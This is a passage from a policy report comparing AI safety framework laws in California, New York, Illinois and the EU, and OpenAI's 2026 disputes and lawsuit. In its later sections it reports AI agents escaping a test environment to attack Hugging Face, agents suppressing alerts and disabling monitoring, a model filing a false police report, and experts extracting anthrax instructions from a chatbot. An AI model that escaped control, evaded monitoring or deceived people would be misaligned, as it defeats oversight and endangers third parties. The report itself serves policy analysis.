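The company posts its framework online, and no state official has to receive, read or approve it. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. It also receives summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. A company may redact its framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it must then keep the full text for five years. The act doesn't give any agency a right to ask for that text, though the attorney general could presumably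 obtain it in a lawsuit. Employees who manage these risks may report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Their reports may be the state's best chance of learning that a company broke a promise when there is no public evidence of it.

SB 53 is more specific about timing. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new model, which the act defines as making the model available for others to use. If the act had applied in March 2025, Google would have struggled to defend releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card. It might still have argued that the release wasn't a deployment, because the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and Google had called the release experimental.

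The act's definition of catastrophic risk also weakens one argument companies use for relaxing their safeguards. It excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", so the risk still counts if a rival's chatbot gives out the same dangerous instructions. Meta, by contrast, compares its models with everything already available, including other AI models. A company in California can still write a competitor-conditional clause into its framework, but it can't use the statutory definition to justify it.

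### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was stricter in its first version. It would have required companies to have their safety protocols independently audited every year and to show state officials the unredacted text, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

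The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains neither the audit nor the right to see unredacted protocols. It covers the same companies as SB 53 and lists the same ten topics. The two states' framework requirements differ by a few words, although the law firm guide *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (Morrison Foerster) describes them as identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Halden's sentence about consulting outside experts might satisfy California's wording, but it does not seem detailed enough for New York's.

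New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers must register with the office and fund it. The office may write rules, including one requiring companies to send it their frameworks. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report. The report may contain anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could compare the frameworks there. California's equivalent report covers only anonymised information about incidents. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but neither the attorney general nor the office has an explicit power to reject a framework as inadequate.

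Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law covers the same companies as the other two states' laws and has the same penalties as New York's. Companies must register from January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements don't begin until January 2028.

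According to Latham & Watkins's summary of the act, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to whatever the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted documents, though the company may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days, and state officials also receive the redacted version.

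The audits mainly check adherence. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes them as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". An auditor could find that Halden had fully complied with its policy without having to consider whether the policy would prevent any harm. The assessment of internal controls goes a little further, since an auditor could report that the person in charge of safety had no real authority.

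It is unclear who will do the audits. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and that AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the companies.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. A company can use the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that it meets those duties. Signing is voluntary, and a company may withdraw at any time, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

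The code is much more specific than the state laws about what a framework must contain. For each main risk, the company has to define "measurable" capability tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must justify the tiers, describe the safeguards each would trigger, and estimate when it will reach the next one. It must add a safety margin, for instance in case its tests have underestimated the model. It may go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

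Halden's threshold would fail the test of measurability because nobody can measure whether a model "meaningfully increases" risk. xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty would pass, but xAI would still have to justify such a loose limit, which might be difficult.

The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its completion. It also receives a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and at least five random samples from each relevant test. Signatories need to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. But most of these companies also have to publish a framework in California.

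The code defines adequacy and adherence separately. At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory must itself assess whether its framework is appropriate for the risks and whether it has followed the framework, listing any lapses and the reasons for them.

Whether the AI Office can overrule the company depends on the AI Act as well as the code. The code does not require the AI Office to approve a framework, and the company chooses its own tiers. But the code does require the framework to be "state-of-the-art", a standard an official can apply. It also defines "appropriate", a word it uses throughout, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whereas the Seoul commitments used the word without defining it.

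Christoph explains that under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official who thought a framework's thresholds were too loose could therefore ask for the reasoning behind them, test the model and order changes. In effect, the office can judge whether a framework is adequate, though it would probably do so after the company had adopted it, and it has no duty to review every framework.

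The duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could investigate and fine companies only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU has postponed its separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms.

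The office may also lack the staff to do much of this. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
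| Existence | Attorney general can sue if there is no framework | Same; an office may also require companies to send theirs in | Same, plus a yearly audit | AI Office receives an unredacted copy |
| Coverage | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | Much the same topics, with a yearly audit | A longer, more specific list |
| Adequacy | No standard | No standard, though "in detail" may discourage vagueness | No standard; auditor assesses internal controls | "State-of-the-art" framework and measurable tiers; AI Office can order changes |
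| Adherence | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue | Yearly audit; attorney general can sue | Yearly self-assessment; AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Trust, but verify

California deliberately left the standards to companies. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener and asked a group of experts for advice. According to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Senator Scott Wiener), the experts' final report in June 2025 endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Wiener then expanded SB 53 to follow that approach and presented the bill as putting the companies'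 voluntary commitments into law.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report of 10 November 2026 by thirteen authors led by Scott Singer. The report argues that AI changes so fast that a government acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the technical expertise. The state therefore trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, verifies their claims, and uses what it learns to write better rules later.

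SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It gives officials incident reports, risk summaries and accounts from employees, but no right to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a company's published results. The Carnegie report calls the act a first step and concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, had reason to be sympathetic to the act because he had helped lead the governor's expert group. He has since moved to Anthropic.

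The Carnegie report describes the level of detail in frameworks as one of California's early choices, which it expects to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. SB 53 doesn't assign that choice to anyone. The Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of covered models and companies, but not the list of topics frameworks must address, and no agency may write rules on what a framework should contain. The attorney general could in effect set a level of detail by suing over a thin framework. Otherwise, the legislature would have to amend the act.

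The worry about acting too early is reasonable. A biological threshold written into law in 2023 would have reflected that year's models and tests, and Anthropic alone has revised its policy many times since. SB 53 requires yearly advice on whether its computing threshold still fits, which suggests its drafters had the same doubt.

But this is mainly an argument against fixing particular numbers in law. The EU's code requires measurable tiers without specifying what they should be, and its "state-of-the-art" standard rises as companies improve. This leaves companies uncertain about exactly what the AI Office will accept. Hochul's complaint about the first RAISE Act was also about uncertainty, so a flexible standard would not easily satisfy everyone.

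Critics attribute the gaps more to industry pressure than to caution. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says in its headline that the act "trades away safety and liability provisions", and blames tech industry lobbying. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly says that New York's audit requirement disappeared after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

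Comparing the two versions of New York's act shows that the requirement for a yearly audit by an independent third party was removed, but the reason is less clear. Hochul wanted more specific obligations, and the audit requirement was already fairly specific, so her stated objection doesn't fully explain its removal. The companies weren't united on audits either. According to the NYU Stern Center, Illinois passed its audit requirement despite fierce lobbying from the tech industry, which Anthropic did not join.

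### Why a vague promise is safer to make

A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording in its framework, because it makes violations harder to prove. Suppose a company normally tests each new model for biological risks for two weeks, but after a rival announces a launch, it stops after nine days. If its framework promised "two weeks of testing", the attorney general needs only the test log to prove a violation. If it promised "appropriate testing", the attorney general has to persuade a court that nine days was too short.

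A company can also remove a promise before breaking it. SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification for a material change, but the justification doesn't have to be good, and no official has to accept it. The company has 30 days to publish the new text, so the public might learn of the change after the company has acted on it. A court might not accept, though, that the unpublished version was in force.

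Fines probably aren't the main reason companies write vague frameworks. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 covers, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. Companies may worry more about bad publicity and about the internal documents that a lawsuit would reveal. But fines this small also wouldn't make a company keep an expensive promise.

Some parts of each law work against this incentive. California bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company writes a vague framework and then tells customers that it tests every model exhaustively, it takes on the legal risk it had avoided by being vague. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have separate documents for their legal obligations, might keep their firmest promises in the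 voluntary document, where breaking one may not count as a breach of the legal framework. They still couldn't mislead people about whether they were keeping those promises.

In New York, the words "in detail" give the attorney general grounds to sue over a framework's vagueness alone, and the new office could add reporting rules if the first frameworks contain little detail.

The audits in Illinois could lead companies to promise less or to make more precise promises. An auditor is more likely than a distant official to catch a broken promise, which gives companies another reason to promise little. But an auditor who can't tell whether a company kept a vague promise may have to say so in the report, as Homewood and colleagues expected, and the company must publish that report. A company that wants a clean report would do better with promises it can prove it has kept, though these could be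 precise and still very modest.

The EU's code has the strongest remedy because a framework can fall short even if the company follows it fully. The code's "state-of-the-art" standard also means that one careful company can raise what the AI Office expects of the rest, unlike competitor-conditional clauses, which give companies an excuse to do less when a rival is careless. The effect could be large if the office applied the standard strictly, since SaferAI graded most frameworks far below the best passages in their rivals' texts. A company that dislikes the standard could withdraw from the code, but it would still have to satisfy the AI Act, and Christoph reports that non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

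### Newsom's proposals and Washington

On 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie report appeared, Governor Newsom's office recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving the standards to them (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and release. The state could order a model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

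Newsom criticised President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". SB 53, which Newsom had signed 14 months earlier, also lets companies write their own standards, but requires them to follow those standards. His office justified a stricter law by pointing to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. This roughly follows the idea of "trust, but verify", in which evidence from the first law leads to a stricter one, although companies and researchers had disclosed many of these incidents independently of SB 53.

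The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. California has already passed two bills that would help with the verification. One sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Officials would still have to decide what the baseline standards should be. They would face the questions that AISI put to companies in San Francisco in 2024, such as where to set a threshold and how to tell whether it was adequate.

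Federal law could also displace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Illinois act lets companies comply with equivalent federal rules instead. In the summer of 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

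## 2026: California's law meets its first alleged violations

A watchdog first accused a company of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, which had earlier graded companies on their Seoul promises, said OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that the company's framework required. The group made a separate accusation against OpenAI in September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, but his case began with a hacking incident rather than either accusation.

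### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) explained in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this rating means a model is good enough at coding to make significant cyber harm easier.

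The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered a commitment in OpenAI's framework to apply special safeguards to models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if the high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The quoted phrase appears in the safety report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the report to clarify it.

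| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity risk | High cybersecurity risk together with long-range autonomy |
| Who can tell whether a model meets the condition | Anyone, because OpenAI announced the rating | OpenAI, from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need the safeguards? | Yes | No |

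Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it before the release. He said he had read the relevant documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading is reasonable as safety policy. A model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances for sabotage, so safeguards against it matter less. But the extra condition makes the promise much harder to check. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on tests it thinks are good proxies. It said the model "did not demonstrate" this autonomy in those tests, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

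The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, since the company's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Those benchmarks may not measure quite the same kind of autonomy, so they don't show that OpenAI was wrong, but they do make it harder to accept a confident claim that the autonomy was missing. A company that can't measure whether a condition is met still has to choose a default. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it was unsure, whereas OpenAI left its extra safeguards off.

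The Midas Project also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI presented its statement as an explanation of the existing text, which would not trigger SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes. But if the statement added a condition, OpenAI had amended its framework in a report about one model, where few people would look for an amendment. A company that could do this at every release could come close to exempting itself from its own framework.

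I would be hard to say how a court would rule.

Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework isn't a contract, and judges tend to be cautious about penalising someone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It disputed only what its Preparedness Framework meant, and doesn't seem to have argued that the framework fell outside SB 53.

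Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which write their own plans.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, including those on AI, but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The office doesn't appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Fortune changed its headline to say that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher in the story. Both changes were fair, since no official had said who was right.

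### Two frameworks and no tiers

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the policy document that SB 53 requires. The law had applied since January, so the Preparedness Framework presumably served as that document until May.

In the new document, OpenAI says it will assess each new model in four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It will assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards. A reader who doesn't know a model's tiers therefore can't check whether OpenAI applied the safeguards it promised.

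On 14 September, Forlini reported that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since May: GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. The system cards for these models didn't mention tiers and had no section matching any of the four categories. The group counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year, each of which could cost OpenAI up to $1 million.

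OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but under the Preparedness Framework, which divides up the risks differently.

| Category in the Frontier Governance Framework | Nearest category in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biology and chemistry |
| Harmful manipulation | None, since OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 |
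| Loss of control | None, according to the Midas Project, though OpenAI does track AI that improves itself |

A patient reader could find much of the relevant evidence on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons under another heading. The missing tiers matter more for manipulation and loss of control, where the older framework has no obvious substitute.

There is evidence that OpenAI took the older framework seriously. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so OpenAI seems to have kept an expensive promise. It said its new security measures had caused "great cost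 and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI appears to have followed its voluntary document, which it calls the foundation of its approach, while failing to publish the results that its legal document led readers to expect. One might have expected a company to follow its legal document more closely than its voluntary one.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices align with particular regulations. On this account, the newer document mostly describes existing work in regulators' terms, which would explain why nobody had produced separate tiers. But if the existing work includes no assessment of loss of control, the newer document has none to describe.

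OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers and kept them private, or it may never have assigned them. Keeping them private would satisfy a promise to assess each model, but it might not meet SB 53's requirement to publish a summary of risk assessments at deployment. Never assigning them would break the framework itself. An official could probably find out which happened by asking OpenAI for the tiers and the dated records behind them. Unlike the February dispute, resolving this one would require no cybersecurity expertise and very little interpretation.

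### From an intrusion to a lawsuit

In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The office also said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California's laws more broadly, which could include SB 53.

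California Attorney General Bonta sued in San Francisco on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and to public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

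He doesn't mention SB 53 or name or quote either of OpenAI's frameworks in the caption or the opening paragraphs. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and a plaintiff can prove one by showing a breach of another statute. But SB 53 is probably not the main basis for the lawsuit. Xinhua reports that the state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which is the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentions SB 53 in its report.

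Bonta's allegation most relevant to the frameworks is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It isn't clear which policies he means. He could mean the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune's reporters have called internal although it is public. In that case, the state is now making the same kind of accusation as the Midas Project. He could also mean unpublished rules for staff who run experiments, which no outsider could have checked before the state investigated.

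Most of the complaint's introduction concerns what OpenAI did and what it told the public. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, which Bonta alleges was misleading. According to him, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during testing and, in the weeks before the intrusion, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it days later.

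The state also compares what OpenAI told investigators with what it told the public. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the total doesn't show how many were dangerous.

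The investigation gave California a way to demand evidence, which SB 53 does not provide, but it worked only partly. Bonta complains that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) opens with the accusation of stonewalling.

The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000. If it counted 100,000 misled customers (an invented figure) the same way, the total would be $500 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a court to order changes in how the company works. For a company of OpenAI's size, such an order could matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

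### What OpenAI said

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and written a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoena.

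He had a point about the other labs. Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents at several companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. But similar incidents at other labs don't show that OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

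In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, OpenAI had also asked California for stricter rules that would require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new rules might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, which would struggle to pay for them.

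Whatever its motives, OpenAI had identified a gap in the law. Companies must publish risk summaries only when they deploy a model, and the agents in the July incident were running on experimental models. A framework has to cover a company's internal use of its models, but if a dangerous experiment never leads to a release, the public may have no system card to compare with the framework.

Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI itself. Boone notes that Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may conclude it is safer to publish less, much as New York employers had reason to withhold bad audits. California could reduce that incentive by making such reports compulsory.

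### Which checks these were

| Case | What the critic compared | Main check | Known response from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Preparedness Framework and the model's safety report | Adherence, complicated by unclear wording | Declined to comment on any investigation |
| GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, September | Frontier Governance Framework and three system cards | Adherence | No announced action on the missing tiers |
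| Hugging Face, July to November | OpenAI's conduct, public assurances and "internal policies" | Partly adherence; otherwise whether testing was safe and public statements were true | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit |

Nobody in these cases alleged that OpenAI lacked a framework. The Midas Project's accusations also didn't depend on OpenAI's thresholds being too weak, and SB 53 would have given the state no standard for judging whether they were.

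The February case shows that an inadequate framework can block a check of whether a company followed it. OpenAI had published a threshold, rated the model and said openly that the model had reached the threshold, which is more than many companies do. The check still stalled because the framework didn't make clear what the rating required OpenAI to do.

The lawsuit fits the four checks less well. Bonta could have brought the nuisance claim against a company that had never published a framework, because that claim depends on whether the testing endangered the public. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people, whether in its framework or elsewhere. Vague wording in a framework gives a company little protection against either claim. But such a case is much easier to bring after something has gone wrong, while officials can enforce a framework before anyone is harmed.

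### Who read the frameworks first

The Midas Project published the first analysis in both framework disputes, and Fortune's reporters covered it for a general audience and asked OpenAI about it. In February, Nolan also asked Bonta's office about the accusation, so the state knew of it about seven months before announcing its investigation.

The public record suggests that officials acted because of the intrusion, not the text. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta's office may have been looking at the February allegation privately, and its refusal to comment is consistent with that. By November its lawyers had clearly compared OpenAI's public assurances with the company's conduct, but they did so after the harm.

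Earlier enforcement might not have prevented the intrusion, because the February dispute concerned a released coding model and the July incident involved experimental ones. But the subject was similar, since the disputed safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. After the June release, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, anyone who compared the GPT-5.6 preview system card with the framework OpenAI had published in May could have noticed that there was no tier for loss of control. No official appears to have raised this publicly at the time, and the Midas Project made its allegation only in September.

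The advocacy groups that sued on 12 November also began with the July incident. They want to halt further development at all five companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are suing under the Unfair Competition Law at least partly because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

On 22 November Bonta repeated his case in his weekly newsletter, saying OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the lawsuit, or on whether OpenAI had to add the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex or publish the missing tiers.

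## Why governments seldom judged the content

Governments asked for safety frameworks and set a deadline, but rarely said in public whether the texts were good. At least seven explanations are plausible, and several could be true together. Each leads to a different expectation about when officials would judge the texts.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main reason |
|---|---|
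| Too few staff able to judge thresholds | More judgements as teams grew |
| No agreed standard of adequacy | No grades, but still a list of who had published and which topics they had left out |
| No legal mandate | Judgements where a law calls for them, and few elsewhere |
| Dependence on companies for access to models | Criticism in private, and public silence about companies with models worth testing |
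| The value of announcing that everyone had signed | Plenty of attention on signing day and little afterwards |
| A change of political priorities in 2025 | More judgement before February 2025 than after it |
| A deliberate choice to let practice develop first | A stated point at which the judging would begin |

Officials reviewed some content in private. AISI invited companies to bring draft frameworks to San Francisco in 2024, and ministers said in 2025 that AISI was discussing frameworks with all major developers. Outsiders can't count those conversations or tell how critical officials were. The evidence therefore shows that officials published few judgements, but it doesn't show that they never read the frameworks.

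### Staffing in London and Brussels

When companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, the AI Security Institute had over 30 technical researchers. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff.

The technical team roughly tripled, but no published judgements of frameworks followed. The frameworks are short, so reading time can't have been the obstacle. People who can judge a biological threshold are much harder to find, but AISI had some. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes four AISI experts repeatedly prompting a chatbot until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. Experts who can do that could probably say something useful about where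 a company should set its threshold.

A staff shortage is a better explanation in Brussels. In the autumn of 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and well over 100 responsibilities, from checking whether companies followed the code of practice to fining them. It had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Transformer attributed the shortage to low pay, hiring that took months and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people had left the AI Office for AISI that year.

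The office has grown since. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that in 2026 the Commission said the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units for compliance and advanced models together had 71 people when enforcement began in August, with about 40 more posts due in 2027. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. These officials have a harder job than a reviewer who publishes an opinion, because a company can challenge their decisions in court.

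### The missing standard

Ministers complained in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that developers' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency". Three years later there was still not much of a common standard. Narayan said in October 2026 that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would help shape a shared understanding of technical standards, and on the same day AISI published its view of the practices that AI companies most urgently need.

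Without a standard, a company that gets a bad grade can dismiss it as one official's opinion. That objection would have had some merit, because outside graders disagreed so much about the companies ranked below Anthropic.

But the lack of a standard explains only why governments did not grade the frameworks. Without a theory of acceptable risk, officials could still report that Mistral had published no framework, or check a framework against the topics in the Seoul commitments. The British government also had its own 2023 list of 42 practices, which fifteen outsiders had applied to six companies within days. If the lack of a standard had been the main obstacle, officials would still have published results like these.

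Officials can also develop a standard by judging documents, as American bank regulators did.

### How regulators reject a plan

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, requires the largest US banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills". A plan explains how the bank could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans.

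In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the resolution plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They told each bank what was wrong and gave them until October to fix the problems. Four banks did, but Wells Fargo's new plan still fell short on simplifying its legal structure and on keeping shared services running. In December the agencies therefore barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after it had corrected the plan.

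The law made this possible. Congress had required the banks to submit plans, given the agencies a test to apply, and let them restrict a bank that failed it. The agencies had also told the banks what they expected, and agency examiners could already see much of what happened inside the banks.

The test for resolution plans was about as vague as some AI companies' thresholds. A plan had to be "credible" and allow an orderly bankruptcy. No one can see whether a plan works until a bank fails, so regulators had to judge in advance a plan for a rare disaster, much as a reviewer of an AI framework would. They clarified what "credible" meant through guidance and several rounds of comments.

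The first banks submitted resolution plans to US regulators in 2012. In 2014 the FDIC declared eleven plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve didn't join it, and the two agencies agreed on a rejection only in 2016. The oldest AI framework dates from September 2023, so going a few years without a formal rejection is less unusual than it may seem. Regulators can also spend years on a plan that nobody uses. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS instead of carrying out its resolution plan.

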